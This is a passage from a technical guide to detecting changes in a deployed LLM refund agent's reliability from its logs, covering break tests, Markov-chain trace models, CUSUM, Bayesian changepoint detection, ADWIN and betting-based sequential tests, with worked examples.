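The spread of failures across batches is another useful statistic. Suppose the shop divides its log into batches of 100 sessions, and the sessions in each batch use the same cached order data. If sessions fail independently at a rate of 2%, the number of failures per batch has a variance of 1.96. If stale data instead raise the failure rate to 11% in one batch out of ten, and the other batches fail at 1%, the overall rate is still 2% but the variance is 10.9.

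In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) study benchmarks in which an agent attempts each task several times. They separate the variation in observed pass rates that comes from differences in task difficulty from the variation that comes from having only a few attempts per task. More attempts per task reduce only the latter. Customers rarely submit the same request repeatedly, so in a live log batches have to take the place of tasks.

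### Breaks at known and unknown dates

When the operator knows the date of a release, a test can ask whether the model's numbers changed on that date. Gregory Chow's test of 1960 does this for a linear regression. The analyst fits the regression once to the whole period and once to each side of the date. Let S be the sum of squared errors of the joint fit, S₁ and S₂ the sums for the separate fits, k the number of coefficients and n the number of observations. The statistic is

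F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)).

Separate fits never have a larger total error than a joint fit, so F is used to test whether the improvement is greater than chance would produce. For outcomes such as success and failure, the analogous statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the two periods separately. With 10,000 sessions on each side of the vendor's change, fitting the periods separately doesn't improve a model with one overall rate, since the rate is 2% in both. A model with separate rates for types A and B gives a statistic of about 24, well above the 5% threshold of 6.0.

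Economists call such a change a structural break, but here it counts as a change of parameter, because the same equation fits both periods with different numbers. The test can reveal structural drift only if the analyst adds a term for the missing relation. For the repeated-lookup fault, the analyst could add a coefficient for the effect of a second lookup on the payment, which would be near zero before the new version of the tool and positive afterwards.

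The Chow test's threshold is valid only if the suspected break date comes from outside the outcome data, for example from a record of releases. An analyst who picks the date after looking at a chart of failures will find false breaks too often. The test also can't separate the effects of two changes that went live on the same day.

The sup-F test works when the date of the change is unknown. It computes F for every date in the middle part of the log and keeps the largest value. The date of that value estimates when the change happened. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Donald Andrews published suitable thresholds in 1993. For one coefficient and a search over the middle 70% of the log, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. Zhang and Esposito used sup-F on their interviewing agent, which a later section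 covers.

Sup-F is better suited to reviewing a log after the fact than to weekly monitoring. The search leaves out the first and last 15% of the log because a split there would leave one of the two fits with few sessions. In a log of 10,000 checked sessions that grows by 500 a week, a new change would take between three and four weeks to enter the searched range. Rerunning the test every week also creates repeated chances of a false alarm, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

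### Events outside the known categories

Some changes produce events that the reliability model has no category for, such as the repeated payment step in a double refund. The operator can count these repeated steps from the tool calls without waiting for anyone to check the refunds.

Suppose 10,000 earlier sessions contained no unmatched steps. With a 95% interval, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 0.3 events per 1,000 sessions. At that rate, the probability of three or more events in the next 1,000 sessions is only about 0.4%, so three double refunds are enough to justify an investigation, although they would hardly change the overall failure rate.

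*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds maps of known steps from twelve public collections of agent traces, where a trace is the record of one run. Each map has a starting state and one state per kind of activity. It allows the transitions found in earlier traces, except for most of those seen only once. The maps needed only 7 to 43 states. In new traces from the same collection, on average at least 99.7% of steps followed a known transition. When the researchers replayed traces from one collection on another's map, at most 51% of steps did.

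An unfamiliar transition may still be normal, because rare steps take a long time to appear. Cho and colleagues calculate that if an agent has 51 transitions and each occurs in at least 1% of traces, the operator would need about 693 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing them all.

The monitoring software can also count a new kind of step as a familiar one if it assigns every step to the most similar known category. The operator can prevent this by setting a maximum distance from the nearest category, beyond which a step counts as unknown.

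### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a procedure that turns agent traces into a Markov chain and tests the chain. The paper's motivating example is also a refund agent, which passes 72% of its test tasks. Its operators want to know how often it would succeed if they allowed it more steps.

TraceToChain first describes each step of a trace as a list of features, such as the tool type, any error code and whether the step was a retry. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps by repeatedly merging the two groups that would increase the variation within groups the least. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated the groups are, determines how many to keep. Each group becomes an intermediate state, such as "plan" or "tool call", and two final states represent success and failure.

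The transition probabilities come from counts. If the agent left state i a total of c(i) times, and went to state j on c(i, j) of those occasions, then with m intermediate states the estimate is

Q(i, j) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (c(i) + m + 2).

Adding 1 to each count keeps the estimated probability of a transition that has not yet occurred above zero. Suppose there are five intermediate states and the agent left "find the order" 93 times, going to "decide" 74 times and never directly to "pay". The estimates are 75/100 for "decide" and 1/100 for "pay". The same formula gives the probabilities of moving from each state straight to success or failure.

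To compute the probability of success within d steps, TraceToChain adds up the probabilities of succeeding at each step:

P(success within d steps) = e (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) r.

Here e is a row that selects the starting state, I is the identity matrix, Q is the matrix of transitions among intermediate states, and r is the column of probabilities of moving directly to success.

In a small invented example, the agent starts with a lookup. It repeats the lookup with probability 20%, moves on to a decision with probability 70%, and fails with probability 10%. A decision leads to success with probability 85%, back to the lookup with probability 10%, and to failure with probability 5%. The agent succeeds within two steps with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. That probability rises to 71.4% within three steps, 77.9% within four, and 81.5% with no limit on steps.

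TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. One check compares the number of steps in successful traces with the distribution the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and the chain passes this check if the p-value is above 0.05.

The check on memory compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one. A second-order chain always fits at least as well, so the check uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters:

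Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first- and second-order chains, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. The first-order chain passes if Δ is positive. With five intermediate states, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain has about 150, so the second-order chain is preferred only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than about 120.

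The paper reports a controlled test of these checks on artificial traces. All 30 sets of 300 traces from a first-order chain passed both checks. Of 15 sets from a chain with second-order memory, the check on success times rejected none and the check on memory rejected all, with Δ between −1,540 and −1,310. Memory can change which steps follow one another without noticeably changing how many steps a success takes.

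The check on success times may also be too lenient in general. The paper reports a separate held-out test that used 400 generated traces in the style of each of seven agent frameworks, with a chain fitted to half of each set and tested on the other half. The seven p-values ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. If the test were well calibrated and the models correct, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of seven values this high would be about 3 in 100,000. A likely reason is that the standard test assumes a continuous quantity, whereas step counts are small whole numbers with many ties.

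In the same test, the predicted and observed shares of traces that succeeded within d steps differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 200 test traces. But the traces came from true Markov chains with added noise, so the result shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain that exists but leaves open whether real agents behave like one. According to the paper, raw traces from two well-known agent benchmarks still need stable descriptions of each step before the same test can be applied to them.

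The paper also leaves online estimation, which updates the transition probabilities as traces arrive, to future work. An operator using TraceToChain on a live log has to refit it to successive batches and find a way to compare the results.

### Matching the check to the change

The memory check caught the second-order traces because it measures whether the next state depends on the last two states. It would miss the refund agent's repeated-lookup fault. The result of the payment depends on whether the agent looked up the order twice, but the state just before payment is "decide" in every session, so a second-order chain predicts that result no better than a first-order chain.

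| Change in the refund agent | A check that misses it | A check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Type A fails less often, type B more often, total stays at 2% | Break test on the overall rate | Break test on separate rates |
| Wrong payments follow repeated lookups | Comparison with a second-order chain | Joint count of repeated lookups and wrong payments |
| Stale cached data make failures cluster | Overall failure rate | Variance of failures between batches |
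| The payment tool causes a few double refunds | Break test on failure rates | Count of unknown transitions |

An operator cannot check for every conceivable fault, and each added check raises the number of false alarms. The operator can reasonably start with checks for the costliest faults, such as double refunds, and then add one or two broad checks on the sequence of steps.

### Checks on real agent traces

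Most evidence on real agents comes from benchmark runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) analyses how dependence between steps affects the reliability of a whole run, and notes that direct measurements in deployed agents "remain scarce".

The benchmark traces suggest that a first-order chain is often a fair but inexact approximation. Cho and colleagues measured how much uncertainty remains about the next action of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. It is 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 given the last two, and still 0.79 given the last three. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), which examined hidden states inferred from reasoning models, a comparison similar to TraceToChain's check on memory instead favoured the first-order chain in the large majority of runs.

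Whether a chain fits therefore depends on how the analyst defines its states. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts when an agent will violate a safety rule. Its states record what data the agent has accessed, what capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible, so the current state includes the relevant history. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) instead uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state affects the chance of a correct answer. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests the same kind of model for traces that fail its checks.

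With enough data, a test can reject almost any simple chain. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) notes this problem in music, where a likelihood-ratio test is more likely to favour a second-order chain for a long piece than for a short one. An operator with millions of logged steps therefore learns little from a rejection alone, and more from measuring the misfit in a reference period and testing whether it has grown since.

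A change of model may also be visible in only some features of the traces. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical success rates on a benchmark of programming tasks but divided their steps very differently between editing and testing. If a vendor replaced one with the other, a test of outcomes could show no change.

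Counting unknown transitions might not help either. Cho and colleagues built one map from the traces of four language models on customer-service tasks. Each model's traces followed it perfectly, partly because the map included transitions from all four. Maps built separately for each model still shared most of their transitions. Successful and failed runs on these tasks also used the same transitions and differed only in how often they used them, so a monitor would have to compare frequencies.

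### A score for every session

To monitor fit continuously, the operator needs one number per session. Cho and colleagues use the average surprise of the steps in a trace:

score = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(step t | current state),

where T is the number of steps. The operator can compute this for every session as soon as it ends, because it requires no labels. It measures how unusual a session is, which is not the same as whether it failed. A related score based only on transitions ranked failed runs above successful ones 72% of the time in one collection of programming traces, but only 45% of the time in the SWE-agent traces, where guessing would give 50%.

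Some monitors apply a threshold to single events or sessions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a program trained only on healthy runs to predict each next step, and raises an alarm when a running score first crosses a threshold. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the model assigns a response a probability of 0.04 and the threshold for surprise is 2.50. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 3.2, which exceeds the threshold. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, such an event occurs about 400 times in 10,000 sessions, so one occurrence is weak evidence of a lasting change.

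The operator can standardize the scores by subtracting the mean that the model implies and dividing by the standard deviation it implies. While the model still fits, the standardized scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The operator should use a fixed copy of the model from a reference period for this comparison, because a model that keeps updating may gradually adapt to the change and hide it. Running an updated copy alongside the fixed one helps with diagnosis, because if the updated copy's scores stay abnormal after its parameters have had time to adjust, the cause is probably structural.

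Some changes leave a model's own score unchanged, as the vendor's change does for the model with one overall rate. The operator can then track how much better a richer model scores. The model with separate rates for types A and B scores better by 0.013 per session before the change and by 0.024 just after it. In a week with 500 checked sessions, this difference has a standard error of about 0.009, so a rise of 0.011 would not stand out. The rise becomes clear only when the operator adds up the excess over many weeks, and the operator needs a rule for how large the sum must be to trigger an alarm.

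## Alarm rules for a stream of results

An alarm rule sets in advance how much evidence of a change justifies an investigation. A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but produces more false alarms. Most examples below use the 500 labelled outcomes the shop checks each week, but the same rules work on surprise scores. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, for instance, applies the CUSUM rule described below to several streams of surprise scores.

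### Comparing one window with another

A simple rule compares a recent window of the log with a reference window. Banks do this with the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants still resemble those on whose data they built a credit-scoring model. If category j has a share q_j of the reference window and P_j of the recent one, then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j / q_j).

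By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. When type B grows from 10% to 30% of the refund agent's traffic, the PSI is 0.27. But an operator who trusted the rule would ignore a tripling of the failure rate from 2% to 6%. The PSI of the outcomes is only 0.046 in that case, because just four sessions in a hundred change category.

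*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports the further objection that these thresholds do not adjust for the sample size or the number of categories. With ten equally common categories and 100 recent sessions, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 sessions, chance would rarely produce a PSI of even 0.002. The index also becomes infinite if one of the windows is missing a category, as last year's log would be missing subscriptions.

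The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does allow for sample size, which makes it too sensitive on a large log. In an example from the same review, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. Du Pisanie and his co-authors propose an effect size instead. For each category, they divide the change in its share by √(q(1 − q)), and suggest treating a weighted average above 0.1 as important. The half-point change scores 0.01 and the tripled failure rate scores 0.29, whatever the size of the log.

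Repeating any of these tests adds false alarms. An operator who tests every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and has an even chance of at least one within two weeks. Testing at the 0.27% level reduces the expected number to about one a year. That level corresponds to limits of three standard deviations, a convention from the control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. However, a Shewhart chart is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest data, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. A shop with slightly too many failures for ten weeks in a row could pass all ten weekly tests.

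### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates evidence from one session to the next. For example, the rule for detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 6% has four steps.

1. Score each session by its log-likelihood ratio, ln[P(outcome | 6%) / P(outcome | 2%)]. A failure scores ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 and a success scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042.
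2. If the change came just before session k, the evidence for it after session n is the sum of the scores from k to n.
3. Since k is unknown, use the starting point that gives the largest sum.
4. Avoid searching for that starting point by dropping any sum that falls below zero, since starting afresh would then give a larger one. This leaves a single running total:

W ← max(0, W + score), with W = 0 at the start.

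The operator raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. A first failure lifts W from 0 to 1.10, ten successes lower it to 0.68, and another failure lifts it to 1.78. While the true failure rate is 2%, the scores average −0.019 per session, so W keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to 6%, the average becomes +0.027 and W climbs.

The floor at zero matters most after a long run of good sessions. After 10,000 good sessions, the log odds had fallen so far that the Bayesian operator who weighed the same two rates needed about 7,000 sessions to recover. W never falls below zero, so 10,000 good sessions delay the alarm no more than 100 do. The date when W was last at zero also gives an estimate of when the change happened.

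### How long an alarm takes

The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* as a monitor's "lifespan" before somebody has to reset it. For CUSUM with threshold b, it is at least e^b. A threshold of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, guarantees an average of at least 100,000 sessions between false alarms, or nearly four years at 500 checked sessions a week. Individual waits vary widely, and with an average run length of exactly 100,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 sessions would be about 10%.

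Detection delay is the number of observations between the changepoint and the alarm. Its expected value is approximately

delay = ln(average run length) / D(new‖old),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Each observation after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the chosen run length requires ln(run length) nats in total. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay as the run length grows. Halme and Koivunen add that George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal for any run length, provided that the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

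The table applies the formula to one false alarm per 100,000 observations.

| Change | Divergence per session | Approximate delay | Time at 500 checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 0.0267 | 430 sessions | 6 days |
| 2% to 4% | 0.0079 | 1,450 sessions | 3 weeks |
| 2% to 3% | 0.0022 | 5,200 sessions | 10 weeks |
| 2% to 2.5% | 0.00059 | 19,500 sessions | 39 weeks |
| Type A better, type B worse, total still 2% | 0 | No detection | — |
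| Type B alone, 11% to 15.5% | 0.0093 | 1,235 type-B sessions | 25 weeks |

Halving the size of the rise makes the delay three to four times as long. A much stricter limit on false alarms adds little to the delay. Raising the run length tenfold, to a million sessions, adds only about 86 sessions for a rise to 6%. The times in the last column exclude the wait for labels, which may be longer than the six days in the first row.

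The delay is shorter when each observation carries more information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its monitor of fabricated text gets about 3.5 nats of information per token (a word or part of a word), under a simplified statistical model of 33 measurements. That is about 130 times what one labelled refund provides when the failure rate rises to 6%.

When the total stays at 2%, the divergence is zero, so an alarm on the total has no signal and can go off only by chance. A chart for type B has a signal, but only 50 of the 500 weekly checks are of type B, so collecting the 1,235 sessions takes 25 weeks. If the shop drew half of its checks from type B, collecting them would take five weeks.

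The fall in type A's failure rate is also evidence. If a chart scores every session with the old and new rates for that session's type, it accumulates 0.0023 nats per session and needs about 4,950 sessions of ordinary traffic, or ten weeks. But the operator would have to anticipate that one type would improve while the other got worse.

The formula is only a first approximation. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper bound of about 530 sessions on the delay for a rise to 6% with the same threshold. More importantly, the guarantee of e^b is very conservative. With a threshold of 11.5, the actual run length of this chart is about 7.5 million sessions, so the operator waits for more evidence than the target requires.

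Halme and Koivunen describe finding the threshold by simulation instead. For the rise to 6%, a threshold of about 7.2 gives an actual run length of 100,000 and cuts the delay to about 250 sessions. For the rise to 2.5%, a threshold of about 4.0 cuts the delay from 19,500 sessions to about 5,300. The smaller rise still takes much longer to detect, but the standard formula overstates the delay.

The operator also has to guess the new rate in advance. On a chart designed for 6%, the scores average above zero only if the true rate exceeds about 3.7%. If the rate rises to only 2.5%, W keeps falling back toward zero, and any alarm is mostly due to chance. Running several charts with different target rates helps, as does a version of CUSUM that estimates the new rate from a sliding window of recent sessions.

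The old rate can be wrong too. Zhou and her co-authors point out that classical thresholds often assume the distribution before the change is known, which is unrealistic for the text that generative systems receive and produce. Even for the refund agent, a reference rate based on 500 sessions has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5-point rise from 2% to 2.5%. Betting-based tests, covered in the next section, can relax some of these assumptions.

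### Watching many segments

An operator who doesn't know where a fault will appear may run many charts at once. Suppose 100 independent charts each check every session for a different kind of error, and each has an average run length of 100,000 sessions before a false alarm. The first false alarm will then come after about 1,000 sessions on average, or two weeks.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, analyse a correction that multiplies the required likelihood ratio by the number of charts, K, which adds ln K to the CUSUM threshold. With 100 charts, the threshold rises from 11.5 to 16.1. The delay in detecting an increase from 2% to 6% grows from 430 to about 600 sessions, which is modest given that the fault could appear in any of 100 places.

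Dividing the traffic into segments has a larger drawback, because each segment collects data slowly. If each session belongs to one of 100 segments, it updates only one chart, so the false alarms don't multiply in the same way. But with equal segments, each chart receives only five checked sessions a week, so collecting 430 sessions in the affected segment would take 86 weeks.

A shop that can make only a few checks can direct them to the segments that look suspicious. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule by Dragalin in which the operator samples one stream until its CUSUM reaches the threshold or returns to zero. If it returns to zero, the operator moves to the next stream. For the refund agent, employees would check furniture claims until the evidence of a problem disappeared, then switch to clothing. The rule is close to optimal in theory when the required run length is very long, but employees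 would miss a fault in furniture while they were checking clothing.

If a rule raises alarms for several segments, the operator also wants to know how many are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a rule with a finite average run length gives no protection against false discoveries. If nothing ever changes, the rule still raises an alarm eventually, and every segment it then reports is a false discovery. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time instead.

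One of their procedures also lowers the evidence required per segment when several segments show a change. In their simulation of 100 streams over 400 time steps, with a limit of 5% on the expected share of false discoveries, a stream that changes alone needs an evidence score of 800,000 to trigger an alarm, but if ten streams change together, each needs only 80,000. This is useful for detecting a vendor's model update, which may affect many kinds of request on the same day.

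### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM keeps only the most likely starting point for a change. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last changepoint. The operator chooses a hazard H, the probability of a change at each session, and a prior for the failure rate after a change. Each run length has its own Beta counts, based only on the sessions since that run began. For every new session, the algorithm takes the following steps:

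1. For each run length r, calculate the probability of the new outcome from that run's counts.
2. Multiply the old weight of r by this probability and by 1 − H. The result is the weight of run length r + 1.
3. Multiply the old weight of each r by the same probability and by H, and add up the results. The sum is the weight of run length 0, which means that a new run begins.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.
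5. Add the new outcome to the counts of the continuing runs, and give the new run the prior.

The forecast for the next session is the average of the runs' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. After 10,000 sessions at 2%, long runs have almost all the probability and the forecast is close to 2%. When the rate jumps to 6%, runs that began near the jump predict the new failures better than the long runs do, and their probabilities rise. If H is one in 10,000, a new run starts about 9.2 nats behind in log probability, and it takes a few hundred sessions at 6% to make up the difference. The forecast then moves to the new rate without a separate decision to reset it. An operator who wants an explicit alarm can raise one when the probability of a short run passes a chosen level.

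The number of possible run lengths grows with every session, but an operator can discard those with negligible probability. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping a tail whose total probability is less than, for example, one in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per session roughly constant.

Adams and MacKay tested their algorithm on measurements from a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters over more than a century. In the stock-market example, the model assumed that volatility was constant between changepoints, and the algorithm estimated when it changed. The algorithm had only the returns, so it could not identify the cause of a change. Adams and MacKay added the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation to the chart themselves.

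### ADWIN

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, an algorithm that keeps a variable-length window of recent results. The window grows while the average stays stable. After each new result, ADWIN looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it drops the older part.

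Let n₀ and n₁ be the sizes of the two parts, n their total, σ² the variance of the results in the window, and m the number for which 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. In the form of the test that uses the variance, ADWIN cuts the window when the averages differ by more than

ε = √((2σ²/m) ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2n/δ).

The operator chooses δ, which limits the risk of a false cut. Dividing δ by n accounts for the many possible cut points. If the window holds 10,000 sessions at a 2% rate and δ = 0.01, a jump to 6% triggers a cut after about 900 sessions. CUSUM needs fewer sessions in the example above, but the operator has to specify both rates in advance, and the two methods' false-alarm settings are not directly comparable.

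The average over ADWIN's window also serves as an estimate of the current rate. It rises from about 2.3% over all 10,900 sessions before the cut to about 6% once ADWIN has dropped the old ones. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that ADWIN accepts any real-valued input, so a team that can't wait for labels could apply it to surprise scores.

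### A date without an explanation

Both algorithms respond to a break by giving old data less influence, one by moving weight to shorter runs and the other by shortening the window. Neither adds a variable to the reliability model or a path to its chain of states. Adams and MacKay assume that observations within a run are independent, and that all runs share a family of distributions and differ only in its parameters.

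This is enough for the jump from 2% to 6%, because the right response is to replace one number with another. It falls short for the repeated-lookup fault, which leaves the overall failure rate at 2%, so neither algorithm would find a break in that rate. The share of sessions with both a repeated lookup and a wrong payment does change, rising from 0.2% to 1.1%. By the delay formula, a CUSUM chart tracking that share needs about 1,180 checked sessions to detect the rise, which takes a little over two weeks.

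The alarm gives the operator an approximate date, which may match the release of the new lookup tool. But restarting the Markov chain on that date would not fix it, because the chain still could not link a wrong payment to the earlier lookups. Someone has to split the payment state, as described earlier.

The date makes that work easier by narrowing the search to a few releases and giving the analyst two periods to compare. The analyst can also restart the model from that date and see whether it still fits badly, as with the updated copy described earlier. Operators who let a CUSUM alarm start retraining automatically, an option covered in a later section, skip this check.

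### Gradual drift, seasons and dependent sessions

The calculations above assume an abrupt change, a stable reference period and independent sessions. Live logs often break all three assumptions.

Suppose the refund agent's failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. On the CUSUM chart designed for 6%, the average score stays negative until the rate passes about 3.7%, which takes more than 16 weeks. Updating the reference rate during the rise makes the drift even harder to detect. A reference estimate with a memory of 1,000 sessions, or two weeks, lags the true rate by about 0.2 points. By the delay formula, detecting a constant gap between 2% and 2.2% would take about 116,000 sessions, longer than the run length of 100,000. The operator needs a fixed reference to see that the rate has doubled in 20 weeks.

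Bayesian changepoint detection can represent the same slope only as a series of steps, and the dates of those steps don't match any event. ADWIN works somewhat better. *FLAME* (2024), a study of drift in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, notes that ADWIN can detect gradual drift because its window can grow long. Even then, the point where ADWIN cuts its window is a poor guide to when the drift began.

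Seasonal traffic has the opposite effect, causing alarms when the agent has not changed. If type B makes up 10% of requests on weekdays and 20% at weekends, and the two types fail at their original rates of 1% and 11%, the overall failure rate moves between 2% and 3% every week. *FLAME* reports that a windowed Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector with a large window becomes too sensitive on strongly periodic data and returns many false positives. The paper describes false positives as less critical than missed errors and suggests removing them afterwards. That may be reasonable when a program handles the alarms, but employees who have to investigate one every Saturday will soon stop.

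The operator can remove a known pattern by comparing each session with the rate expected for its type, or each December with earlier ones. Comparing sessions by type would remove the weekend effect from the chart. The effect of the winter sale is harder to remove, because a shop has only a few past sales to compare with, and this year's customers may differ from last year's in ways that the two request types don't capture.

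Dependence between sessions can greatly shorten the run length. Suppose the log has always had the stale-cache pattern described earlier, in which one batch of 100 sessions in ten has a failure rate of 11%. Nothing has changed, but a bad batch adds about 8 points to W on average, and one with somewhat more failures than that average pushes W past the threshold of 11.5. The chart would then raise a false alarm every few thousand sessions, despite its guarantee of at least 100,000. Charting one result per batch would avoid this, but the chart would respond more slowly.

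Correlation also reduces the information in each observation. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) derives the divergence for a series in which each value depends partly on the previous one. If the coefficient on the previous value is 0.5 both before and after the change, a given shift in the long-run average carries a quarter of the information it would carry in an independent series with the same random disturbances. The expected delay is then about four times as long.

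CUSUM can still work if each score compares the probability of an outcome under the old and new conditions, given the earlier sessions. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the delay formula then still holds if the average log-likelihood ratio settles at a constant value. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this conditional approach may suit streams of language-model interactions better than the classical one. However, the conditional approach requires a model of how sessions normally depend on one another, and a new shared cache or memory can change that dependence too.

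## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones, and changed inputs from changed behaviour

When an alarm shows that the live log has changed, the operator still has to find out whether the change is harmful, and whether it is in the customers' requests or in how the agent handles them. A shift is harmful if it raises the failure rate, or another measure of loss, above a tolerance the operator set in advance. Testing for harm requires labels, or assumptions that can replace them.

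### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

When the shop starts to require a photograph for damaged-goods claims, customers send the same messages as before, but the failure rate for those claims rises from 10% to 22%. A monitor that uses only the incoming requests cannot detect this change, even with a larger log or a better statistic, because the requests have the same distribution under both rules. If it raises a false alarm in one month out of 20 under the old rule, it will raise an alarm equally often under the new one.

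Adding the agent's replies and tool calls helps detect some changes. If the vendor alters the model and the agent starts to pay larger refunds, the amounts in the log reveal the new behaviour, although they don't show whether the larger refunds are wrong. The photograph rule leaves no such trace, because the agent behaves as before and only the correct answer has changed. A modest number of labels would reveal it. Among 100 checked damaged-goods claims, we would expect about 10 failures at the old rate, give or take 3, and about 22 at the new rate.

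Without labels, an operator can estimate the failure rate only by assuming that part of the old relation still holds. Under covariate shift, the failure rate for each type of request stays fixed, so the operator can combine those rates with the new traffic shares to get 6% after the winter sale. Under label shift, the retry rates stay fixed at 60% of failed sessions and 10% of successful ones. If 13% of all sessions now lead to a retry, the estimated failure rate is (13% − 10%) / (60% − 10%) = 6%.

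Each estimate is wrong if its assumption is wrong. After the photograph rule, the first method still gives a failure rate of 3.6%, although the true rate is 6%. If the only change is that customers become less patient, and 13% of successful sessions lead to a retry, the second method gives 9.4%, although the true rate is still 3.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call such assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. Their example is an epidemic in which more people fall ill while mutations and partly effective vaccines change the symptoms, so neither assumption holds.

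### Betting against "no change"

Labels arrive a few at a time, and repeating an ordinary test after each batch raises the chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard lower bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time met that rate when they checked it once, but was soon wrong more often when they kept checking as the data grew.

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of a false alarm however often the operator looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the claim is that the refund agent fails in 2% of sessions. Before each checked session, the gambler stakes part of her wealth on a failure, at odds of 49 to 1, which are fair if the claim is true. With a stake m·λ of her wealth, where m is the claimed rate, her wealth changes as follows:

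wealth ← wealth × (1 + λ(y − m)), with y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

If the true failure rate is 6%, the best choice of λ is about 2.04, which means staking about 4% of her wealth each time. A failure then multiplies her wealth by 3 and a success by about 0.96. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a 6% failure rate divided by its probability at 2%. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios.

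While the rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the rate is 6%, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of 0.0267 per session. Starting from 1, her wealth reaches 100 after about 170 sessions, which is a third of the number the shop checks each week.

A gambler who stakes 1% of her wealth needs about 320 sessions for it to reach 100. One who stakes 15% eventually loses almost everything, even though she is right about the rise, because the many small losses outweigh the occasional large win. A gambler doesn't need to know the new rate in advance, because she can adjust λ after every session, as long as each stake depends only on earlier results.

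The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the claim is true and the gambler starts with 1, then

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose she stops as soon as her wealth reaches c. Her bets are fair, so her expected wealth when she stops cannot exceed 1. If her chance of reaching c were above 1/c, those cases alone would push her expected wealth above 1. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the operator checks after every session for years.

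This guarantee is stronger than a long average run length, but the gambler loses wealth during a long good period, which delays her alarm. A long good period also delayed the Bayesian operator who weighed the same two rates.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by giving the gambler a new unit of money before every session. Her total then follows

total ← (1 + total) × multiplier.

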